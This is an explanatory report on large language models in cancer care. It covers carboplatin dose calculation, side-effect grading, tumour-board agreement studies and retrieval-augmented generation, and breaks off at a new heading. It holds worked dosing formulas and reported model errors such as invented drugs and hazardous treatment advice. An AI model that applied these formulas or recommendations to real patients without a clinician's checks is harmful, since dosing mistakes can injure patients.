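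Our second invented patient is a 70-year-old woman with ovarian cancer who weighs 60 kg. Her creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys work poorly, is 1.2 mg/dL, and her oncologist wants an AUC of 5. The Cockcroft–Gault formula estimates how much blood her kidneys clear of creatinine each minute. For a woman it includes a factor of 0.85:

clearance = (140 − age) × weight × 0.85 / (72 × creatinine)

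clearance = (140 − 70) × 60 × 0.85 / (72 × 1.2) ≈ 41 mL/min

The Calvert formula turns this into a dose. It uses the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), the rate at which the kidneys filter blood, and adds 25 for the drug that leaves the body in other ways:

dose in mg = target AUC × (GFR + 25)

Substituting the estimated clearance for GFR gives a dose of 5 × (41.3 + 25) ≈ 332 mg. The table shows how three plausible mistakes would change that dose.

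| Mistake | Clearance | Dose | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41 mL/min | 332 mg | None |
| Reading creatinine as 0.8 instead of 1.2 | 62 mL/min | 435 mg | 31% more |
| Leaving out the factor for women | 49 mL/min | 368 mg | 11% more |
| Entering creatinine in µmol/L (106) as if it were mg/dL | 0.5 mL/min | 127 mg | 62% less |

The first mistake could easily happen if the model took her month-old result of 0.8 from an old letter. If the estimate of 41 mL/min is right, 435 mg would give her an AUC of about 6.6 instead of 5. The dose would not look odd to a doctor, because 435 mg is normal for a patient with better kidney function.

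Ordinary software does the arithmetic reliably, and many hospitals already have prescribing systems that contain such formulas. Once programmed to include the factor for women, these systems will not omit it. They can also reliably read a value that comes directly from the laboratory's database with a test code, date and unit. They cannot easily read a scanned letter from another hospital, but an LLM can help with this. The safest approach is for the LLM to find the result and show the doctor where it came from, and for a conventional calculator to work out the dose. The calculator also needs limits on the values it accepts, or it will calculate a dose from a creatinine of 106 mg/dL without any warning.

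A dose of 332 mg may be wrong even if the lab result is read correctly and the dose is worked out with a calculator. *Prevention and Management of Carboplatin Nephrotoxicity*, a review from August 2026, explains that Calvert and colleagues based their formula on measured kidney function in 31 patients. Many hospitals now estimate kidney function from creatinine instead, which often makes the dose too high. A frail patient with little muscle produces less creatinine, so the estimate can overstate her kidney function, and her oncologist might want to measure it directly.

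A rise from 0.8 to 1.2 within a few weeks would itself be a warning. The formula is accurate only when creatinine is stable. If her kidneys are still getting worse, her true clearance is below 41 mL/min and even the correctly calculated dose is too high. The oncologist would want to know why her creatinine had risen before giving any carboplatin. Software can flag the rise with a fixed rule, but finding the cause may mean asking whether she has been vomiting or has started a new painkiller.

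*User Beware*, a case series from October 2026, tested six free tools on kidney problems of this kind, though the prompts were about an antibiotic rather than a cancer drug. The tools included ChatGPT, Claude and OpenEvidence, a tool for doctors. One prompt described a 25-year-old woman weighing 60 kg whose creatinine had doubled to 3.0 mg/dL in a day and who had passed no urine for 24 hours. The Cockcroft–Gault formula would give her a clearance of 27 mL/min, even though her kidneys had almost stopped working. The case series found the tools' dosing advice inaccurate and inconsistent. A few difficult prompts cannot show how often this happens, but they show that a doctor should not rely on such a tool for dosing when kidney function is changing quickly.

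### Grading side effects

After treatment, oncologists grade each side effect from 1 (mild) to 5 (fatal) on a standard scale, the US National Cancer Institute's Common Terminology Criteria for Adverse Events (CTCAE). The grade often determines whether the patient receives the next dose, and at what strength.

Grading blood counts also means comparing them with fixed limits. Under version 5 of the scale, from 2017, a neutrophil count of 1.1 billion per litre is grade 2, and a count from 0.5 to just under 1 billion is grade 3. Conventional software can assign these grades without error if it uses the version of the scale that the hospital has chosen, so using an LLM for this step only adds a risk of mistakes.

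Other side effects are graded without a laboratory value. Nerve damage from oxaliplatin is usually grade 2 if it interferes with tasks such as shopping or using the telephone, and grade 3 if it stops the patient from washing or dressing. A note saying that the woman with colon cancer "struggles with buttons" could fit either grade, so someone has to ask her for more detail. Zitu, Manne and colleagues (2025) point out in *Large Language Models for Drug-Related Adverse Events in Oncology Pharmacy* that much of the evidence behind decisions to delay or reduce a drug is in free-text notes like this, which conventional software handles badly.

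Language models can find some of this evidence, but their accuracy varies. *Large Language Models for Adverse Drug Events*, a 2025 review, describes several smaller models that classify text instead of answering questions. A version of PubMedBERT trained to find and grade inflammation of the oesophagus after radiotherapy achieved an average F1 score of up to 0.92. It also found every true case that the hospital's diagnosis codes had missed. A Japanese system for detecting nerve damage from taxanes, another group of chemotherapy drugs, caught only about 61% of cases, so an oncologist who relied on it to decide when to reduce a dose would miss about two in five patients with nerve damage.

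Published tests of general LLMs on this task can be well out of date. In *Extracting adverse event nature, severity, timelines and resulting interventions from clinical notes*, Guillot, Miao and colleagues (2026) studied patients who had received CAR-T therapy, which uses the patient's own modified immune cells. The paper appeared in August 2026 but used a version of GPT-4 from March 2023. A current model would probably extract more of what the notes contain, but it still could not grade a symptom that nobody had asked the patient about or written down.

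## What happens when models are given real cancer patients?

In most studies of real cancer patients, researchers give a model the information a tumour board had and count how often it recommends the same treatment. *Applications of large language models in tumor boards*, a systematic review, found 31 studies from 2023 to 2025, covering 3,845 patients. Most used past cases. In the larger and newer studies described below, agreement ranges from about 30% to 95%. Much of that variation comes from what the researchers told the model, which patients they included and how closely a recommendation had to match.

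### The Korean liver cancer registry

The largest study found some of the lowest agreement between the models' recommendations and the treatments patients received. In *Evaluating the clinical utility of large language models for hepatocellular carcinoma*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2026) used registry data on 13,614 South Korean patients diagnosed with the most common type of liver cancer between 2008 and 2020. In March 2025 they gave ChatGPT 4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5 each patient's blood results, liver function, fitness and tumour measurements, along with American and European guidelines, and asked for the single best treatment. Gemini 2.0 named the treatment the patient had received in 32.7% of cases, ChatGPT 4o in 31.1% and Claude 3.5 in 26.8%.

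The table gives ChatGPT 4o's results by Barcelona Clinic Liver Cancer (BCLC) stage. The last column compares death rates between patients whose treatment matched the model's recommendation and patients at the same stage whose treatment did not, after adjusting for other recorded differences.

| BCLC stage | Patients | Treatment matched | Death rate when matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (early) | 4,064 | 28% | 26% lower (hazard ratio 0.74) |
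| B (intermediate) | 5,265 | 39% | No clear difference (1.01) |
| C (advanced) | 4,285 | 24% | 65% higher (1.65) |

In stage A, the most common disagreement was that ChatGPT 4o recommended surgery for patients whose doctors had destroyed the tumour with heat or used TACE (transarterial chemoembolisation), which delivers chemotherapy into the tumour's blood supply and then blocks it. In stage C, the model often recommended the drug sorafenib for patients who had received TACE or only supportive care.

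The ASCO Post's *HCC* reported that the models gave appropriate, guideline-aligned recommendations in straightforward early cases. Yang and colleagues compared the models only with the treatments given. The 28% match can't confirm or refute the claim, because the doctors may have departed from the guidelines, often for good reasons.

The format of the question may also have lowered the scores. Each model received the patients' data as a spreadsheet file and was asked to fill in a treatment column. Given thousands of rows, a chatbot may write a short program that applies one rule to each stage instead of assessing each patient. ChatGPT 4o's results fit this explanation, since it had 2,079 matches in stage B and the same number on conventional TACE, the standard treatment for that stage. The same model might do better if a doctor described one patient to it in full.

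### Why the survival difference does not show that the advice helped

No doctor saw the model's recommendations, so the survival figures do not show that doctors should follow the model in early disease and ignore it in advanced disease. A match means only that the doctor had chosen the treatment the model later named. Doctors choose partly according to how well the patient is, which also affects survival.

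Suppose two patients have similar small tumours, one in a healthy liver and the other in a badly scarred one. The model recommends surgery for both. The surgeon operates on the first patient but chooses transarterial chemoembolisation (TACE) for the second, who might not survive losing part of his liver. Only the first patient's treatment matches the model's recommendation. He will probably live longer, but much of the difference in survival comes from his healthier liver.

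The registry data show this pattern. In stage A, the matched patients were about three years younger than the others and had better liver function. In stage C it was the other way round. The model recommended drugs or supportive care, while doctors often gave TACE to patients with better liver function and less widespread disease. The cancer had spread beyond the liver in 62% of the matched patients and 24% of the others.

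Statistical adjustment removes only some of this bias. In stage A, the death rate was 37% lower in matched patients before adjustment, 26% lower after it, and 15% lower when the patients were instead reweighted to make the two groups more alike. Neither method can account for facts missing from the registry, such as whether a surgeon could reach the tumour. Yang and colleagues attribute the survival pattern to differences between the patients. Some patients who had TACE might still have lived longer with the surgery that the model recommended, but finding out would take a randomised trial.

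### Colorectal and pancreatic cancer

Agreement was much higher in *Assessment of Large Language Models in Colorectal Cancer Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Decision-Making* (2026), which covers 300 patients at a hospital in Ankara. The researchers prepared a standard summary of each case and gave it to Gemini 2.5 with the US National Cancer Institute's colorectal cancer guidelines. Gemini chose the same type of treatment as the tumour board in 85.0% of cases (kappa 0.79). There were only six types, such as surgery, palliative chemotherapy and surveillance. Two senior board members then compared the details, including the drug regimens, and found full agreement in 81.7% of cases. They rated 83.7% of Gemini's recommendations as safe and 16.3% as potentially risky or harmful.

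Gemini also agreed with 90% of the board's decisions to order more scans or molecular tests. This is encouraging for patients like the woman with colon cancer, because models handled missing information badly on the NCCN-based benchmark. But the task in Ankara was easier, because the prompt asked for further investigations and a response could count as agreeing on the type of decision even if it named a different test.

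The 85% is probably too high for a patient like her. Most of the 300 patients came to the board for a decision about treatment after surgery, and only 17% had stage IV disease. Gemini's recommendations differed from the board's more often for patients with stage IV disease, and even more often for those whose cancer had returned.

The study also tested MedGemma 27B, a medical model that the hospital ran on its own computers. It chose the same type of treatment as the board in 70% to 74% of cases, depending on its settings, and about 62% of its recommendations were rated safe. It did worst when the board chose surgery or another procedure, agreeing in only 11% to 22% of those cases. But MedGemma did not receive the guidelines, because the hospital's set-up could not handle text that long, so the comparison does not show that medical training is less useful than general ability.

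A newer model scored below 85% in a smaller study. *ChatGPT concordance with guidelines and tumour board treatment recommendations in gastrointestinal cancer*, from November 2026, tested GPT-5.4 Thinking, supplied with the German guidelines, on the cases of 30 patients who had had surgery. Its advice fully agreed with the guidelines for 21 of them (70%), including eight of ten with pancreatic cancer, eight of ten with stomach cancer and five of ten with colorectal cancer. Five of the other nine answers were major deviations. With so few patients, the differences between cancers could easily be due to chance.

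The highest agreement was in pancreatic cancer. In *Large Language Model Versus Multidisciplinary Team*, a model chose the same broad category of treatment as a Chinese hospital's board for 119 of 125 patients (95.2%), including all 22 with metastatic disease. Surgeons rarely operate on pancreatic cancer that has spread, so knowing the stage is nearly enough to determine the category. The study included fewer than half of the 269 patients the board had discussed and had no data on how the others differed.

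A model can do well overall and still fail a whole group of patients. *Pancreatic Tumour Boards and AI Decision Limits* reports that LLaMA 3.3 came close to a tumour board's decisions when a case clearly called for surgery or palliative care. With the same prompts, it identified none of the patients who needed chemotherapy before surgery. Adding worked examples to the prompt helped it find some of them, but it then misclassified many other patients. The missed chemotherapy cases matter because treatment before surgery is one route to a possible cure.

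### Lung cancer

The strongest result in the models' favour is in *Evaluating Large Reasoning Models Versus Human Multidisciplinary Teams in Lung Cancer Decision-Making* (2026). It tested GPT-5-Thinking and Deepseek-v3-r1 on 100 consecutive cases from the lung cancer board in Split, Croatia. The models read the same reports as the board, with identifying details removed. Some reports were incomplete or listed findings out of order, and 38 patients had not yet completed staging. Each model recommendation cost less than one US cent. Two lung oncologists from other hospitals graded the models' and the board's unlabelled recommendations from 1 to 5. GPT-5-Thinking averaged 4.90 on the first 50 cases and 4.79 on the other 50, compared with 4.14 and 4.34 for the board.

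The grades are not quite comparable, though, because the model's is an average of separate grades for its advice on scans, pathology and treatment, while the board received one overall grade. For treatment alone, GPT-5-Thinking scored 4.82 in the first half and 4.46 in the second, when it was only 0.12 above the board's overall grade. The two oncologists may also have recognised the models' answers by their length and structure. Before agreeing on joint grades, they gave the board the same grade in only 31% of cases, and one was much stricter than the other.

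The study is therefore good evidence that independent specialists found GPT-5-Thinking's advice acceptable, and weaker evidence that its advice was better than the board's. Only three of GPT-5-Thinking's 100 recommendations received a grade of 2 or lower for treatment or usefulness, compared with 16 for Deepseek-v3-r1. The worst errors were dangerous. One recommendation was to give the immunotherapy drug nivolumab to a patient with an aortic aneurysm and a blood clot, without discussing the risk. In other cases, a model proposed intensive treatment when spread to the lymph nodes was suspected but unconfirmed, without first recommending the test that would have confirmed or ruled out the spread.

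Older models did worse in similar studies. The Croatian paper cites a breast cancer study in which GPT-3.5 agreed with the tumour board in about half of cases.

### Blood cancers

In *Clinical decision support in hematological malignancies using a case-grounded AI agent*, Zoller, Kalz and colleagues (2026) tested HemaGuide, an agent built in Heidelberg. It runs on a hospital's own computers and supplies an LLM with guideline flowcharts and similar cases from more than 2,000 past tumor board discussions. For 555 patients from another hospital, in Munich, its recommendations agreed with the tumor board's in 81.8% of cases.

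A recommendation counted as agreeing with the board's if it scored at least 8 out of 10, with up to 4 points for the drugs, 2 for the aim of treatment and 4 for adapting the dose and risks to the patient. This is a much stricter test than choosing among six types of treatment. In about half of the disagreements across all patient groups, the recommended regimen differed from the board's but still followed guidelines. In Munich the share was 57%, and if those answers counted as agreement, HemaGuide's agreement rate there would be about 92%.

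Zoller and colleagues also ran HemaGuide for a month in Heidelberg without showing its advice to the board. It made its recommendations the day before each meeting and agreed with the board's decision for 53 of 64 patients (82.8%). With so few patients, the true rate could be from about 72% to 90%. Across 664 cases in three tests, the researchers found only two with an invented drug, fact or treatment history.

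These results depend on the whole system. In a separate test of 15 cases, the full agent scored at least 8 points on 13, while a plain LLM did not reach 8 on any. The main tests also left out some of the hardest records. The Munich study excluded 87 cases because diagnostic information was missing, and the Heidelberg trial excluded 28 of 92 consecutive cases. The high scores are therefore weak evidence of how HemaGuide performs when a decisive result is missing.

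### Testing models alongside working tumour boards

In another prospective study, at a cancer hospital in Hyderabad, India, the tumour board and ChatGPT, using either GPT-4 or GPT-5, separately considered the same 106 patients, who had tumours at 21 sites. According to ESMO Daily Reporter's *Is artificial intelligence a reliable partner for multidisciplinary tumour boards?*, they agreed fully on the main question for 54.7% of patients, partly for 33.0% and not at all for 12.3%.

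When ChatGPT and the board agreed only partly, the evaluators preferred ChatGPT's answer (19.8% of all patients) more often than the board's (13.2%). ChatGPT's advice therefore matched the board's or seemed preferable for about three-quarters of patients. Agreement was highest on whether to aim for a cure, at 84.6%, and lower on the choice of drugs and further tests. ESMO Daily Reporter does not give separate results for GPT-4 and GPT-5, which is a serious gap because the models were released more than two years apart.

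In *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations* (Buhr, Müller and colleagues, 2026), a tumour board in Mainz, Germany, read recommendations from two small models, gemma-3-12b and gpt-oss-20b, for each of 17 patients. The models ran on an ordinary laptop so that no patient data left the hospital. The board made its own decision before reading the recommendations, and could change it only if a model had raised something the board had overlooked or misjudged.

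The board changed only one plan, adding an examination after gemma-3-12b flagged an incidental finding on a CT scan that nobody had followed up. Otherwise the advice was poor. Gemma-3-12b's first choice matched the board's full first-line treatment for six patients (35%), and gpt-oss-20b's did for seven (41%). Board members considered the advice potentially hazardous in 27% of their ratings for gemma-3-12b and 17% for gpt-oss-20b.

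Gpt-oss-20b may have seemed safer partly because it often deferred the decision. For seven patients, it gave no clear treatment recommendation and suggested more examinations. It called for a PET-CT scan before further advice for five patients, although the board requested one for only one patient. Deferring a recommendation to get more tests is useful when the results would change the treatment, but otherwise it can delay treatment and expose the patient to unnecessary radiation.

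The same research group had earlier tested other models on 25 simulated patients. *Assessment of decision-making with locally run and web-based large language models* reports agreement of 84% for ChatGPT-4o and 92% for Llama 3. Buhr and colleagues compare these figures with agreement on whether to aim for a cure. On a stricter measure, which required the same first-choice treatment, the earlier models scored 52% and 48%. The scores for the real patients were lower still, but the models were different and 17 patients are too few to show why.

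The next table compares the main studies.

| Cancer and country | Model or system | Patients | Information supplied | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liver, South Korea | ChatGPT 4o, Gemini 2.0, Claude 3.5 | 13,614 | Registry data and guidelines | Treatment received | 27% to 33% match |
| Colorectal, Turkey | Gemini 2.5 | 300 | Prepared summary and guidelines | Board's type of treatment | 85% match |
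| Lung, Croatia | GPT-5-Thinking | 100 | Reports written for the board | Oncologists' grades of the board | 4.8 to 4.9, board 4.1 to 4.3 |
| Blood, Germany | HemaGuide | 555 and 64 | Board documents, guidelines and past cases | Board's detailed plan | 82% and 83% match |
| Various, India | GPT-4 or GPT-5 | 106 | The board's cases | Board's answer to the main question | 55% full, 33% partial match |
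| Head and neck, Germany | Gemma-3-12b, gpt-oss-20b | 17 | Board registration form | Board's first-line treatment | 35% and 41% match |

### What happens when the model reads the original record

The tests in the table differ in too many ways to show how much the input matters, but a study from outside oncology isolates its effect. *Assessing the Limitations of Large Language Models* (Roeschl, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) used the records of 80 patients in Berlin with severe aortic stenosis, a narrowed heart valve. A team of heart specialists had chosen open surgery for 24 of them and a new valve inserted through a catheter for 56.

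Nine models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, chose between the two treatments under four conditions. They read either the original discharge letters and test reports or a short summary by doctors, each with or without a summary of the guideline. With the original reports alone, kappa ranged from −0.47 to 0.22, so the best model was only slightly better than chance. With both summaries, kappa ranged from −0.02 to 0.63.

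Most of the improvement came from the case summaries. Adding the guideline text to the original reports raised DeepSeek-R1's kappa from 0.22 to 0.40 but made little difference to the other models. Several models seem to have misread the records. PaLM 2, for example, recommended the catheter procedure for a 56-year-old man at very low surgical risk, citing severe frailty and a previous heart operation that were not in his record.

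The summaries made the task much easier for the models by listing the facts that the specialists normally use to decide. Once it had those facts, a simple program that followed the guideline's flowchart did as well as the best LLMs. The result shows that a good score on prepared summaries may not carry over to original records. It does not show how a current model would do, because all the models tested are now old. The reports were also in German, which may have made the task harder for some of the models.

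The Croatian lung cancer result suggests that newer models handle untidy text better. But those reports averaged only about 1,100 tokens (words or pieces of words), perhaps two pages, and a full cancer record can be a hundred times longer. In *Challenges in AI Based Tumor Board Case Summarization and Recommendations* (2026), Yim, Damm and colleagues gave models from the GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen families long series of clinical notes from US and German centres, with up to 100,000 tokens per patient in one dataset. Cancer specialists gave the models' case summaries average ratings of 3.57 to 4.59 out of 5, but rated their treatment recommendations at only 2.0 to 3.6.

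Long records are hard for models partly because the decisive fact may appear once among hundreds of irrelevant ones, or in two versions with different dates. Roeschl and colleagues cite an experiment in which lengthening a text from 250 to 3,000 tokens lowered models' reasoning performance by 26%. The order of the information can also matter, as the study of abdominal emergencies showed. In Mainz, the models sometimes overlooked earlier radiotherapy recorded in the documents and mistook a biopsy for removal of the tumour.

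Other facts are missing from the text altogether. A surgeon on a tumour board can look at a scan and judge whether a tumour can be removed, but the models in these studies received only written reports or a few measurements. The Korean registry did not record where in the liver the tumour was. LLaMA 3.3 had particular trouble with pancreatic tumours that surrounded blood vessels and with findings that might or might not be metastases. Assessing either depends heavily on how a specialist reads the scan.

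### Which patients the models find hardest

Models often do worse with frail patients. The systematic review *The utility of large language models in oncological multidisciplinary team meetings* lists overtreatment of frail patients and occasional life-threatening recommendations among the models' weaknesses. It also rated a third of the studies it covered as highly biased. The Ankara paper cites a study of 100 colorectal patients in which GPT-4 agreed with the board less often about patients aged 77 or over and those at high surgical risk. In the Ankara study, Gemini's agreement with the board did not vary significantly with age, fitness or other illnesses, so newer models or fuller case summaries may reduce the problem.

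Rare and advanced cancers are often harder as well, because guidelines cover them in less detail and patients have usually had several treatments already. *Feasibility and Concordance of a Large Language Model (ChatGPT-5)*, a blinded study of 242 patients with gynaecological cancers, found that the model did worse on complex cases. It cites another study of 599 patients in which ChatGPT-5 agreed well with the tumour board overall but less well on advanced or recurrent disease.

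Stage alone does not reliably predict difficulty, though. The pancreatic model agreed with the board about every metastatic patient, and ChatGPT 4o matched Korean doctors most often in intermediate liver cancer. Agreement seems to depend on how many reasonable choices remain. Options for metastatic colon cancer may include several drug combinations, liver surgery and a clinical trial, so a model has more ways to differ from the board.

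The choice of treatment also depends on where the patient lives. Yang and colleagues had to tell the models when newer liver cancer drugs had become available in South Korea, because a model might otherwise recommend a drug the patient could not have received. HemaGuide's flowcharts include Heidelberg's own procedures, and Zoller and colleagues tested HemaGuide only at two German university hospitals with similar access to treatment. A hospital with fewer drugs would have to replace the flowcharts and past cases, and could not assume agreement would stay above 80%.

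### What agreement with a tumour board can show

A high agreement rate may simply mean that most patients needed the same thing. *Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology* reports that models agreed with about 60% to 70% of 107 board decisions about cancers of the liver, pancreas and bile ducts, 77 (72%) of which were for chemotherapy. If agreement meant choosing the same type of treatment, recommending chemotherapy to everyone would have matched the board more often than most of the models did. In Mainz, gemma-3-12b agreed with the board on whether to aim for a cure for 16 of 17 patients, but always answering "cure" would have matched the board for 15.

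Kappa corrects for agreement by chance, which is especially useful when there are only two options. *Analysis of large language model decision making* (Buonaiuto, 2026) used both kappa and the plain agreement rate to compare GPT-4o with clinicians on early breast cancer, where the options were hormone treatment alone or with chemotherapy.

Agreement also depends on how detailed the comparison is. Yim and colleagues cite a study of 115 patients with gastrointestinal cancers in which GPT-3.5 agreed with the board on the broad treatment in 83% of cases but on the exact chemotherapy in only 65%. For the woman with colon cancer, a model that proposed panitumumab without a RAS result would still match the board's broad plan of "palliative chemotherapy".

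A model can also give different answers to the same case. When researchers gave ChatGPT-5 each gynaecological case three times on the same day, its answers were fully consistent for only 37.2% of patients. Some differences may have been minor, but a doctor who asked once would not know whether asking again would change the answer.

Buhr and colleagues point out that the board's decision is only one of several that may be acceptable. In Yim and colleagues' study, specialists often gave high ratings to answers that differed substantially from their own. A model that agrees with a board 80% of the time might be as good as a second board, or much worse, depending on how often two boards agree.

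TrialX's *Benchmarking Large Language Models* describes a registered study in which two independent boards for each type of cancer will consider the same cases as the models. The researchers will compare the boards' and models' answers with a list of recommended, acceptable and unsupported options fixed in advance. The cases are synthetic, so the study will give a fairer standard but will not test the models on original records.

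Even perfect agreement with the board would not show that a model helps patients. A model that only repeats what the board would have decided may save time or help a hospital without specialists, but it cannot improve that board's decisions. The only plan that changed in Mainz was revised because the model's output included something the board had missed, and a concordance score would count that as a disagreement.

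None of these studies has measured prospectively whether patients live longer or have fewer side effects when their doctors use a model. The studies in Hyderabad and Heidelberg measured agreement, and the one in Split measured oncologists' grades. The Korean survival figures come from patients whose doctors had no advice from a model. Buhr and colleagues report that the advice changed a plan, but not what the extra examination found.

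## Can retrieval, several models or confidence checks close the gap?

Retrieval helps most when the answer is a single entry in a reliable database, such as the drug approved for a particular mutation. It helps less with planning a patient's whole treatment. A second model from another company can catch some of the first one's mistakes, and doctors can treat disagreement between answers as a sign that a recommendation is doubtful. But models often make the same mistake, and then comparing answers will not reveal it.

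### How retrieval works

Suppose a hospital sets up retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) to help the oncologist of the woman with metastatic colon cancer. Software first splits NCCN's colon cancer guideline into passages of perhaps a few hundred words. A smaller model then converts each passage into a list of numbers called an embedding. It is trained to give similar embeddings to passages with similar meanings. The stored embeddings form an index.

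When the oncologist asks which drugs the patient should have first, the same small model converts the question into a list of numbers too. The software compares that list with the one for each passage, usually by cosine similarity:

similarity = (q · p) / (|q| × |p|)

Here q is the list for the question and p is the list for the passage. The top line multiplies each number in q by the matching number in p and adds up the results. Dividing by the bottom line corrects for the size of the numbers. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but if each list had only two, a question at (0.8, 0.6) and a passage at (0.6, 0.8) would have a similarity of 0.96, close to the maximum of 1.

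The software puts the best-matching passages into the prompt, and the LLM writes an answer that cites them. Kreimeyer, Canzoniero and colleagues tried this at Johns Hopkins with published cancer research. They point out that an off-the-shelf model can use the passages without further training. When NCCN changes a recommendation, the hospital only has to replace the document and rebuild the index.

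### Where retrieval goes wrong on a guideline

A passage with high similarity to a question is about the same subject, but it may not apply to the patient. NCCN's pages for tumours with working and with defective mismatch repair use many of the same words, because both list drugs for metastatic colon cancer. If the oncologist's question doesn't mention mismatch repair, the search could return the wrong page. A question about a woman whose breast cancer has spread to her brain may contain so much about her earlier drugs that the search returns the drug pages instead of those on brain metastases. In the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, models did worst at this kind of move between pathways, and a search based on wording could reinforce the mistake.

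Flowcharts cause a different problem because, on many NCCN pages, arrows show which treatments belong to which patients. Software that extracts only the words may produce "resectable", "unresectable" and two lists of treatments, with nothing to connect them. *CancerGUIDE* used o3, a model that can interpret images, to turn NCCN's lung cancer flowchart into a decision tree. This can preserve the branches, but an expert still has to check the tree, since one misread arrow would affect every patient whose case reaches that branch.

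Splitting a guideline into passages can also separate a treatment from the footnote that limits it. The passage that lists panitumumab might match the oncologist's question well, while the footnote about RAS mutations is in another passage that ranks too low to be included in the prompt. A hospital can avoid this by attaching each footnote to every treatment it restricts before building the index. The model may still fail to apply the footnote, as in the Korean insurance study, where models missed footnotes although they were given the whole document.

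An index that still contains an old edition of a guideline can return outdated advice that matches the question perfectly. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TumorBoard*, tested this with a system for brain tumours in which several LLM agents play different specialists. When they replaced a current guideline clause with an older version, harmful recommendations rose from 3.9% to 7.2%. Their figures deserve less weight than most in this section because none of the authors has a clinical affiliation, and two of the paper's tables give different rates of harm (6.8% and 11.7%) for what seems to be the same version of the system.

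Better retrieval would not remove all of these errors. In the MedGUIDE test, the best model got more than a fifth of the questions wrong even with the correct NCCN decision tree in the prompt, which is what a perfect search would supply.

Citations make an answer easier to check, but they can also make it look safer than it is. A model could quote the NCCN guideline on panitumumab accurately and still recommend the drug for a woman whose RAS status is unknown. An oncologist who checked the citation would find a genuine passage but would still have to notice that the patient did not meet its conditions.

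### Matching a drug to a biomarker

The best results for retrieval in oncology come from a narrower task. In *A context-augmented large language model for accurate precision oncology medicine recommendations*, Jun, Tanaka and colleagues (2026) combined an LLM with the Molecular Oncology Almanac, a database that links the molecular features of tumours to approved drugs. The Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston developed the database, and experts update it monthly or quarterly.

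Dana-Farber's experimental AI assistant correctly answered 93% of about 100 realistic questions from Boston-area oncologists (Dougherty, *Dana-Farber Researchers Create Experimental AI-based Oncologist's Assistant*). With so few questions, its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 86% to 97%. On questions the researchers made up, its accuracy reached 95% (Chau, 2026, *Dana‑Farber Researchers Develop AI Assistant to Help Oncologists Navigate Precision Cancer Treatments*).

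It is less clear how much of this accuracy came from retrieval. Dougherty reports that GPT-4o, a model from 2024, scored 85.9% to 89.3% without the database. A preprint of the study, *Implementing a context-augmented large language model to guide precision cancer medicine*, gives 54% to 69% without retrieval and 91% to 99% with it. Another version of the preprint gives 62% to 75% without retrieval and about 94% to 95% with it. The accounts may differ in the questions they cover or in what they count as correct. Retrieval removed about half of the errors if Dougherty's higher figure is the right baseline, and more than two-thirds according to either version of the preprint.

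In the preprint, results were much better with a structured database, in which each entry has separate fields for details such as the drug and the biomarker, than with the same kind of information written as ordinary text. Accuracy with the text was only 73% to 85%. Precision, the share of recommended drugs that were in the answer key, was 49.0% with the text and 79.9% with the structured entries. Even with the structured entries, then, about one in five recommended drugs was not in the key. The high accuracy figures can hide this because the researchers counted partial matches as well as exact ones.

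When the database contained no approved drug for a patient, the model sometimes invented one. Jun and colleagues then changed a setting to make the model's output less varied, and it began to report that it had found nothing. This helps because "no approved drug" is the right answer for many patients. Dougherty writes that the team has not yet explained other wrong answers and that the system is for research only.

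Retrieval suits this task because the question contains nearly everything needed to find the answer. If the woman's tumour has a BRAF V600E mutation, a search for "colorectal cancer" and "BRAF V600E" finds the entry for encorafenib, and the model mainly has to copy it out. The test may also have been easier than clinical practice. Its 234 pairs of drugs and biomarkers probably came from the almanac, in which case the database contained every answer.

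An approved drug is only part of a treatment plan. Her oncologist also has to decide which chemotherapy to combine it with, whether she could tolerate both, and whether surgeons might be able to remove the metastases after a few months. These decisions affect one another, and no database entry contains the answers. Until her test results arrive, there is no known mutation to look up, so a system that matches drugs to biomarkers perfectly could still omit the tests she needs.

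Researchers have often tested such systems on very few cases. *Expert-Guided Large Language Models for Clinical Decision Support* (2024) introduced MEREDITH, which combines retrieval with Google's Gemini Pro to suggest targeted treatments. Its developers evaluated it on ten fictional patients. Ten cases can show developers what to improve, but they are too few to estimate reliably how often a system fails. Even if it answered all ten correctly, its true accuracy could still be 69%.

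### Planning a whole treatment

Retrieval also improves broader recommendations, but the size of the improvement is uncertain. *Precision Oncology in Non-small Cell Lung Cancer* cites an early study in which GPT-4's concordance rose from 57% to 84% when researchers gave it relevant context. *Guideline-anchored retrieval-augmented generation outperforms baseline and literature-only configurations in gynecologic oncology* (Dukes, Yost and colleagues, 2026) found that retrieval from guidelines did better than retrieval from research papers or no retrieval. But the three systems used different underlying models, so the sources may not explain the whole difference.

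Two oncologists applied the same scoring method to 216 vignettes of leukaemia, brain metastases, and breast, gastrointestinal and gynaecological cancers. A system that retrieved NCCN passages scored higher on average than an unrestricted LLM or one that relied on research papers, and it lost fewer points for invented facts. Serious failures were rare in leukaemia but frequent in gynaecological cancers and brain metastases, even though the answers read fluently. In breast cancer, most of the serious failures involved treatments that depend on a biomarker. Omitted biomarkers were also a problem in gastrointestinal cancers, and that mistake could harm the woman with colon cancer.

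The broadest evidence for retrieval comes from outside oncology. Wu and colleagues compared four clinical retrieval tools with the four best general models on the NOHARM benchmark of specialist consultations. The tools did better as a group under all three conditions: no added instructions, a request for complete recommendations in 200 words, and the same request with 500 words. Their scores also fell less when doctors added details that should not have changed the advice.

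Retrieval may not be the only reason the clinical tools did better than the general models. Asking for complete recommendations improved the general models but made the clinical tools worse. Wu and colleagues think the developers had already given the clinical tools carefully written instructions. Since most severe errors on NOHARM are omissions, a good instruction to be thorough could help as much as a good search. But the general models still did worse than the tools when given such an instruction, so instructions probably don't explain the whole gap.

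The review *Multimodal Artificial Intelligence in Lung Cancer* reports the opposite result, with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 outperforming specialised clinical tools such as OpenEvidence on three medical benchmarks. The two findings are compatible because a retrieval tool may run on a weaker model than the newest general-purpose models, and retrieval adds little on questions that a strong model can answer from memory.

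Liu and colleagues isolated the effect of retrieval by testing the same model with and without it on 360 brain tumour cases. With retrieval, the F1 score for recommended actions rose from 0.61 to 0.66, and the share of harmful recommendations fell from 14.2% to 11.3%. If these figures are reliable, retrieval prevented about a fifth of the harmful recommendations.

### What a second model can add

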